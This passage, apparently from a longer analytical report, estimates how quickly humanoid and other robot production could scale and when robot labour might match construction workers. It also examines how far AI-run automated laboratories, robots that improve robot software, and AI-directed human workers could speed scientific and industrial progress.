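Better hands would make the shortage of reducers worse. Denain and Rivière report that Tesla's current humanoid, Optimus, has roughly 50 actuators (motor units that move a joint) in each hand, and that such hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. The same supply would then be enough for only about 170,000 humanoids. But many warehouse and light factory jobs don't require such hands.

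Suppliers can also expand. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, but not the clean rooms that chipmaking requires. Denain and Rivière think it reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand for robots surged, they think output could rise 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Building new factories adds a further delay, usually under a year in China and two years or more in the West. Denain and Rivière estimate that converting an existing American car plant takes only 6 to 10 months. In early 2026, for example, Tesla announced that it would stop making two car models at its plant in Fremont, California, and use the space for its Optimus robots. The first production-quality robots came off the line by October, according to a Chinese report on the company's results (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*).

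The conversion therefore took about as long as Denain and Rivière would predict, but full output will take much longer. The line is designed to make a million robots a year. Tesla has not disclosed how many it makes now. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that 20,000 a week, roughly the designed rate, was at least a year away. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the slowest supplier limits how fast Tesla can build it. Musk expects to deliver robots to customers only in late 2027, citing problems with hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Tesla also plans to have the first 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks to produce training data, so much of the early output will not add to the workforce.

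Tesla is building a second plant in Texas, where it eventually wants to make 10 million robots a year. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that work began at the end of March 2026 and that most of the main steel frame was up by September. That is quick for a Western factory, but builders still have to finish the structure and install the production lines.

### What wartime production suggests

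Denain and Rivière looked at earlier cases in which a sudden need forced manufacturers to expand. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year before and after each shock, so 1.25 means growth of 25 per cent.

| Case | Yearly factor before | Yearly factor after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
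| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases and apply it to an imagined surge in demand at the end of 2027, when robots suddenly become able to do most manual work. They assume that humanoid output has by then reached 200,000 a year and is doubling every nine months, or growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.4 to 2.2 gives a yearly growth factor of 3.5 to 5.5. Three years of such growth would raise output to roughly 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

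The upper end looks too high. It requires output to grow 5.5-fold a year for three years, faster than any case in the table, including synthetic rubber, an industry that started from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière's own estimates based on factories and components are lower. They think a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck with reducers. To go from 200,000 to between 5 and 10 million in three years, output would have to grow 2.9- to 3.7-fold a year, and American tank production grew faster than that.

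Four-legged robots are simpler to make, and the same method gives a central estimate of 8 to 15 million a year. Drones could reach 100 to 200 million a year because workshops can assemble them without special factories. Ukraine's suppliers passed 2 million a year that way. Neither type could do much construction work beyond inspection.

### Converting the car industry

Todd reaches a much larger number in *How quickly could robots scale up*. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each weigh 135 billion kilograms in total. If car factories could produce half that weight in humanoids of about 80 kilograms each, they would make roughly a billion robots a year. Todd thinks the conversion might take less than five years. Without car factories, growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year.

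Weight may be the wrong measure, since much of a car is a simple steel shell and a humanoid is full of small moving parts. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory makes about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, close to the 0.1 vehicles per square foot of a car plant. At that rate, the world's car factories have enough floor space to make about 80 million humanoids a year, a twelfth of Todd's figure. The 0.09 figure comes from the planned output of one small factory, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. A billion humanoids would also need about 4 billion cycloidal gearboxes, 2,000 times present output.

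A reader of Todd's post suggested that combat aircraft production in the Second World War rose about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. The reader therefore guessed that a wartime effort using only human labour might raise humanoid output tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. Todd replied that wartime production had not quite kept up that pace for five years, but that early profit margins of 90 per cent or more would give manufacturers a huge incentive.

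The reader expected superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to raise production to a billion robots a year within about a year. It could learn from decades of manufacturers' data and, in a week, plan how to refit factories to make a million robots a year. Carrying out that plan would take about six months. The reader argued that good management matters this much because Musk's SpaceX seems to move about five times faster than its rival Blue Origin. Todd agreed that superintelligence might bring another fivefold speed-up.

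Tesla will take at least 21 months to go from announcing its conversion to producing robots at a rate of a million a year, so the reader's six months would be three to four times faster. That speed is conceivable for a single plant. Going from a million to a billion in another six months is much harder to believe, because thousands of suppliers would have to expand in step.

In Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman also calculates that a converted car industry could make a billion human-sized robots a year. He argues that once AI can do office work better than people, manual labour will be scarce. To overcome the initial shortage of robots, former office workers could build the first waves, even without training, because an AI could direct them through a phone and headset. Shulman adds that even factory workers spend only a limited part of their time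 moving things by hand.

After that, Shulman expects the number of robots and factories to double in less than a year, and later within months. Like Davidson and Hadshar, he allows for the cost of building new factories every year, but he thinks mass production and better designs would cut other costs enough to make up for it. In another interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he responds to the objection that construction could not speed up a hundredfold. He points out that the amount people build has already risen by far more than that since there were only 10 million people with stone axes, and argues that a larger population of robots would build more for the same reason.

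### Why some expect decades

Fei-Fei Li, co-founder of the AI company World Labs, said in December 2025 that robots might take 20 years or longer to reach widespread everyday use because they had few real commercial uses (TMTPost's *Robots May Take 20 years or More to Reach Mass Use* (2025)). Brooks treats research, engineering a solid product, and mass adoption as separate stages, each of which takes time. Starship's delivery robots, an example from Timothy B. Lee, have spread slowly, which fits that view.

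These forecasts disagree less than they seem to. Todd and Shulman start counting once software can do most manual jobs, and Shulman also assumes that superhuman AI runs the whole expansion. Li and Brooks start from today's robots and include the years it takes to make them useful and reliable. Someone could believe that capable robots are 15 years away and that factories would then make a billion of them within five years. The forecasters still disagree about whether AI can shorten the time it takes to test hardware, fix faults and persuade customers. Tesla's problems with its robots' hands and durability suggest this work still takes years, though Tesla had no superhuman AI to manage it.

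### From production to working robots

The estimates of when robots would match construction workers use three production paths for humanoids and any other general-purpose robots that can do manual work. All three paths start from 54,000 robots in 2026.

The low path follows market forecasts. IDC (2026) expects shipments of just over 510,000 robots in 2030, and the research firm Omdia expects nearly 2.6 million in 2035, according to Gizmochina (2026). After that, output grows by 30 per cent a year, a rate that Todd says many large companies have sustained for long periods.

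On the middle path, factories make 2 million robots in 2030. This is consistent with production reaching a rate of 3 million a year by the end of 2030, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable. Output then grows by 50 per cent a year.

On the high path, robot output is 6 million in 2030, which is consistent with an annual rate of 10 million by the end of that year. If the recent doubling time of just under seven months lasted, output in 2030 would be about 7 million. After 2030, output on the high path doubles every year, close to Binder's estimate for an automated economy, until it reaches a billion robots a year.

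Todd gives a robot that never stops a lifetime of three years, or about 26,000 hours. A robot working 6,000 hours a year would reach that total in a little over four years, so the calculation uses a four-year lifetime for every robot.

| Path | Made in 2030 | Made in 2035 | In use, end of 2030 | In use, end of 2035 | In use, end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 million | 2.6 million | 1.1 million | 6.8 million | 27 million |
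| Middle | 2 million | 15 million | 3.3 million | 37 million | 280 million |
| High | 6 million | 190 million | 8.6 million | 360 million | 3.8 billion |

At Denain and Rivière's density, the high path's factories would need more than twice the floor space of all the world's car plants by 2035. That seems implausible unless robots did much of the work of building the factories.

### Dates of parity

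Most robots will work outside construction. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecasts that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will take 72 per cent of humanoid installations in 2027. The table below assumes that construction, which employs roughly 6 per cent of the world's workers, gets a tenth of the robots. That share is probably too high at first, because building sites are difficult for robots to work on.

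According to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), the United States installed 38,000 industrial robots in 2025. That was about 6.3 per cent of the world total, and the calculation assumes the country would have the same share of general-purpose robots. It compares the robots' work with that of about 10 million construction workers in the United States and 215 million worldwide (the middle of the earlier estimate), and keeps both numbers constant.

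On the middle path, for example, 37 million robots are in use at the end of 2035, so 3.7 million work in construction. Each works 6,000 hours a year at an effectiveness of 0.2, which makes it equivalent to 0.625 people. Together they do the work of 2.3 million people, or about 1 per cent of the world's construction workforce.

The table gives the year in which robot labour in construction reaches 3, 10 and 100 per cent of human labour there.

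| Path | Effectiveness | US 3% | US 10% | US 100% | World 3% | World 10% | World 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 2044 | 2049 | After 2050 | 2046 | 2050 | After 2050 |
| Low | 0.5 | 2041 | 2046 | After 2050 | 2042 | 2047 | After 2050 |
| Low | 1 | 2038 | 2043 | After 2050 | 2039 | 2044 | After 2050 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 2037 | 2040 | 2046 | 2038 | 2041 | 2047 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 2035 | 2038 | 2044 | 2036 | 2039 | 2044 |
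| Middle | 1 | 2033 | 2036 | 2042 | 2034 | 2037 | 2043 |
| High | 0.2 | 2033 | 2035 | 2039 | 2034 | 2035 | 2040 |
| High | 0.5 | 2032 | 2034 | 2037 | 2032 | 2034 | 2037 |
| High | 1 | 2031 | 2033 | 2036 | 2032 | 2033 | 2036 |

These dates depend most on how fast production grows. At an effectiveness of 0.5, robots reach 10 per cent of American construction labour in 2034 on the high path, 2038 on the middle path and 2046 on the low path. Raising effectiveness from 0.2 to 1 brings that milestone forward by only two years on the high path, four on the middle and six on the low. When output doubles every year, it grows fivefold in little more than two years, so making each robot five times as effective brings the date forward by about that much.

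But production would depend partly on effectiveness. Hardly anyone would buy hundreds of millions of robots that did a fifth of a person's work per hour, and production of a robot as good as a person would not stay on the low path for long. The likelier combinations are therefore the low path with an effectiveness of 0.2, the middle path with 0.5 and the high path with 1. In the low combination, robots would do the equivalent of 3 per cent of American construction labour in 2044 and reach parity some time after 2050. They would reach the same two levels in 2035 and 2044 in the middle combination, and in 2031 and 2036 in the high one.

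The middle and high paths also depend on robots becoming useful soon, since Denain and Rivière's ranges assume that demand will surge at the end of 2027. If it surged five years later, most of those dates would slip by up to five years. If a billion fully effective robots were made in one year, as in the fastest view, a tenth of them could do more work than all the world's construction workers by the end of that year.

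The number of hours each robot works affects the dates less than the growth of robot production does, but 6,000 hours a year is optimistic for a building site, where noise rules and waits for other trades leave machines idle. If robots worked a single shift of 1,920 hours a year, and the lighter use made them last ten years instead of four, most dates would be about a year and a half later on the high path, a little over two years later on the middle path and three years later on the low path.

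Specialised machines such as self-driving excavators would bring the dates forward slightly, but there are no good production figures for them.

As in the simple construction model, output would grow measurably faster well before parity. On the middle path, where robot labour grows by about 50 per cent a year, robots would add one percentage point to the industry's growth when they supplied 2 to 4 per cent of its labour, so the 3 per cent columns show roughly when this would happen. Parity comes eight or nine years later on that path, and four to six years later on the high one.

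The economy would be very different by the time robots matched the world's 215 million construction workers. If a tenth of all robots worked in construction, the whole fleet would by then do the work of 2.15 billion people, about 60 per cent of today's human workforce.

Robots would match construction workers sooner if more of them worked in construction. If every robot did so instead of one in ten, the middle path would reach most milestones almost six years earlier. Firms could save a similar amount of time by concentrating construction robots on the sites that matter most for industry. About 1.2 million Americans build factories, power plants and data centres. If all US construction robots worked on those sites at an effectiveness of 0.5, they would match that group in 2038 on the middle path, six years before they could match American construction workers as a whole.

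## Whether technological progress could speed up with few robots

Matching the labour of the world's construction workers would take almost 140 million robots, if each ran 6,000 hours a year at half the effectiveness of a human worker. Invention may need far fewer, because far fewer people do the manual work it depends on. If the world has about 10 million researchers and they spend a third of their time on hands-on work, about 2 million such robots could do all of that work.

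Adding enough robots to match the human labour in laboratories would not double the pace of invention, though. Doubling the labour would double the number of experiments only if there were enough instruments and samples, and experiments are just one part of research.

### Thinking and experiments

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues write that scientific research has two main bottlenecks, the physical work of running experiments and the intelligence needed to plan them and interpret the results. AI is easing the second much faster than the first. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that the microbiologist José Penadés gave the company's Co-Scientist system a problem about antibiotic resistance. Within two days, its top suggestion was the explanation that his team had spent most of a decade working out and had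 not yet published. But someone still has to test such suggestions.

Mathematics and computer science are the main fields that could speed up greatly without any robots, because a computer can often check the result. Chemistry and biology need samples, instruments and manual work, and some waiting is unavoidable because cells have to grow and reactions have to finish. Medical researchers also have to wait for patients to respond to treatment. Fields such as fusion energy need large machines before the main experiments can begin.

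A simple model shows how much faster thinking would help. Let T be the speed of thinking and E the speed of experimental work, both relative to today, and let w be the share of research time that now goes on thinking. If researchers alternate between the two, then

pace of research = 1 ÷ [w/T + (1 − w)/E]

If thinking and experiments each take half of a ten-month project, making thinking ten times as fast shortens the project to five and a half months. Work then proceeds 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking could only double the original pace.

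This version may be too pessimistic, because good thinking can replace some experiments. Economists often represent this kind of partial substitution with the formula T^w × E^(1 − w), which has no upper limit.

| Share of thinking (w) | Thinking 10 times as fast, no substitution | Thinking 10 times as fast, partial substitution | Experiments 10 times as fast, no substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
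| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 1.2 |

There is a little evidence that AI can choose better experiments. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two, and neither worked in tests on human liver cells. The AI system Co-Scientist picked three, and two of them worked. Five drugs are far too few to measure the advantage. In the first version, with w at one half, thinking ten times as fast would raise the pace 1.8-fold. If AI also halved the number of experiments that each advance takes, the pace would rise 3.3-fold.

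Laboratory robots become more valuable as thinking gets faster. With w at one half and no substitution, doubling the speed of experiments today would raise the pace of research by a third. If thinking were already ten times as fast, the same doubling would raise it by 83 per cent. This is partly why Trammell and Korinek consider the effect of automating research without automating production uncertain.

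### Automated laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. Smith and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells.

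Each robotic cart in the laboratory holds one instrument, such as a pipetting machine or an incubator, and arms and a track carry samples between carts. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny reactions, software checked that the robots could make them, and GPT-5 used the measurements to design the next round. In six months the system tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The cost of a standard test protein fell to $422 a gram, from $698 in the best earlier result.

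That is about 200 mixtures a day. A person typically runs only a few experiments a day, and rarely more than about ten in organic chemistry, according to *Infrastructure First* (2026). At ten per person, the laboratory did the work of about 20 people, though the comparison is loose because an organic reaction takes longer to prepare than a well on a plate. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives a larger advantage, with thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens.

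Ginkgo's staff still wrote all the robots' procedures, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and reformulated some that the machines dispensed badly. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet and to a paper describing the previous best recipe. Staff had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract, so nobody can say how much of the gain was due to GPT-5. The recipe may not work as well for other products, since only six of 12 other proteins appeared clearly in a standard test.

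The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic materials by mixing and baking powders. It runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. But when a rack jams or a sample spills at night, work stops until a student logs in from home and tries to fix the problem.

Its best-known result led to a dispute. In 2023 the A-Lab team reported making dozens of new materials within days. The chemist Robert Palgrave soon questioned the results on the social network X. According to Chemistry World, Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the laboratory, replied in December 2023 that a person could certainly analyse the samples better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. The following March, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), who included Palgrave, published their criticism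 in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. About two years after the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team explained in *Author Correction* that the materials were new to the laboratory's prediction system, "not necessarily new to science". They also re-examined the measurements by hand, confirming 36 of the 40 reported successes and finding the other four inconclusive.

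The robots made the materials in days, but people took about two years to settle what they had made. A laboratory that produces results 100 times as fast will not speed up science 100-fold if experts have to check each one. Software can do some of the checking. In a Google experiment, AI agents running a pipetting robot selected what looked like a better molecule, but a control test showed that it did not recognise its target. The agents then changed their design rules and did better in the next round, according to Zhang (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*. Scientists still reviewed the plans and supervised the robot.

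Most automated laboratories can run only the procedures that engineers built them for. Even on existing equipment, preparing a new experiment is "surprisingly slow", according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026). The same difficulty in switching to new tasks has kept industrial arms in high-volume factories.

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, tried to remove it by having GPT-6 Astra set up the laboratory as well. Their system built a simulation of the room from photographs and equipment manuals, practised in it, and refined its movements on real robots. It prepared and measured a plate of quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals. For another experiment, it designed a missing vial holder, printed it and installed it with a robot arm.

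The AI was too slow to control every movement, so it turned successful attempts into ordinary programs that could run without it. Researchers prepared the starting chemicals, approved plans, supplied facts that the cameras could not show, and settled arguments that the AI agents kept repeating. Bai and colleagues demonstrated their most ambitious plans only in simulation, with teams of robots working across several workstations and floors. They have not yet measured how much engineering time the system saves.

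Remote control could also reduce the number of staff on site. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026), people steered a robot arm to finish an interrupted transfer, replace a missing holder and pick up a dropped vial. This still takes human time, but one person could look after several laboratories if faults were rare.

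### Robots that improve robot software

Research on robot control may need especially few machines, because every compatible robot can use a better program as soon as it exists. If new software raised the effectiveness of a million robots from 0.2 to 0.25, it would add as much labour as building 250,000 more robots with the old software.

In ENPIRE, a project of the chipmaker NVIDIA and two universities, AI agents do this research on eight stations with two robot arms each. People first help the agents write programs that judge whether each attempt succeeded and then put the objects back. This can require as little as a few minutes of example recordings and some feedback. The agents then work without human help, reading papers, changing the training code, testing it on the robots and copying each other's best ideas.

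*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 99 per cent on tasks such as putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. However, the robots could retry up to eight times, so they may often have failed on the first attempt. Real objects were also harder than simulated ones. Three AI systems learned to push a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two failed with a real block.

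Going from one robot to eight cut the time to master the block from about five hours to two, and the time to master the pins from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Learning was therefore only about two and a half times as fast with eight times as many robots, a gain of roughly a third for each doubling of the fleet.

The robots were idle while their AI agents read logs, wrote code and summarised one another's work, and the cost of running the agents grew faster than the number of robots. Each additional robot would therefore bring a smaller gain until the agents became faster.

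Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the results "suggestive at best" (Clark, in *Import AI 463*) and notes that such a system can learn only tasks it can score and reset automatically. A robot can pull out a pin and try again, but it cannot easily undo a weld or a poured foundation. The method therefore suits factory assembly better than construction, at least for now.

### Human workers under AI direction

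AI could also speed up physical work by telling people what to do. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold before there are many robots. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would instruct each of them, improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later podcast with Davidson, still treats this as the first phase of rapid industrial growth.

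The tenfold figure is the product of three rough estimates. The ranges below for workers and firms come from the studies that Davidson and Hadshar cite. The range for the number of workers runs from nobody switching jobs to Davidson and Hadshar's own figure.

| Source of the gain | Their estimate | Range | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 to 2 | Few people can match the best |
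| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.7 to 3.7 | The best firms may owe their lead to better equipment and staff |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1 to 2 | Office workers may not switch |
| All three multiplied | 12, rounded to 10 | 2.6 to 15 | The gains may overlap |

The middle factor is the most doubtful. A firm with excellent workers looks well run, so multiplying the first two factors may count part of the same gain twice. AI advice also cannot quickly give every company the machinery of the best one. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this and use a gain of two- to fourfold, instead of sixfold, when they estimate how much AI management would speed up factory construction.

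More labour also needs more materials and equipment. If doubling labour raises output by only 41 per cent, as in the simple construction model with *a* at 0.5, the first and third factors together double output instead of quadrupling it. The total gain is then sixfold, or about twofold at the bottom of the ranges. Even a twofold gain would match what robots would achieve at parity if other inputs kept up. It would also double the robot labour needed to match human builders, since each builder would do twice as much.

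Davidson and Hadshar expect the speed of this change to depend on human adaptability and regulation. Many workers would object to a camera that records every movement, and unions or privacy laws might block it. Workers may also refuse to match their fastest colleague's pace, or be unable to sustain it without injury. Doubling the manual workforce would require huge numbers of office workers to take physical jobs, often in another town. High pay would persuade some of them, but others would be too old or unwell. Licensing rules could also keep newcomers out of electrical work, where American builders most need help.

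The same method might help in laboratories sooner, because it could begin with a few thousand technicians who already know how to use the equipment.

### Experiments that need large buildings

Bench science needs some construction, but not much. Carnegie Mellon University's automated laboratory has over 80 major instruments in 60,000 square feet, according to *The convergent laboratory* (2026). It would take 1,800 such laboratories to match the floor space of the factories that Denain and Rivière think would make 10 million humanoids a year.

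Reaction time was not the main limit in the protein experiment either. The mixtures usually took 20 hours to react, so the six rounds needed at least five days of waiting out of six months. More robots and better preparation could have shortened most of the remaining time.

For technologies that require large experiments, however, the pace of invention depends on construction labour. Suppose a new kind of power plant takes two years to design, six to build and two to test. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the project still takes 8.2 years. Extra laboratory robots would do little to shorten it, but doubling the speed of construction would cut it to 5.2 years.

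Davidson and Hadshar accept that some technologies may not advance faster until industry has begun to expand, because researchers will lack the facilities to test them. Google DeepMind reports that many scientists already struggle to get enough time at existing facilities, and that automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields. Scientists would wait longer for facilities if AI produced many more ideas to test.

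### Estimates for particular technologies

The number of robots needed to invent something therefore depends on the technology, and hardly anyone has worked this out case by case. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but seldom about how difficult particular inventions are. It cites Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. That timing depends as much on how difficult those technologies are to develop as on how capable the AIs are.

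Epoch AI proposes defining one technology precisely, stating how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machines they control, and then estimating the time or resources they would need. It knows of only one public example, in which Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that the system could double within weeks. A system of present solar panels could not double that fast because the panels take too long to generate as much energy as was used to make them, so the result depends on the new design as well as on the robots.

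One objection is that the future is too uncertain for such estimates. Epoch AI replies that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did, but admits that it picked successful examples. Tsiolkovsky showed that such a rocket was possible but not how long it would take to develop, which is the relevant question here.

Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligent AI would do. Epoch AI answers that if a billion AIs as good as human experts could develop a technology within a few years, more intelligent ones could too. More intelligent AIs might also succeed where the billion could not, by finding a method that needs fewer experiments or a smaller test plant.
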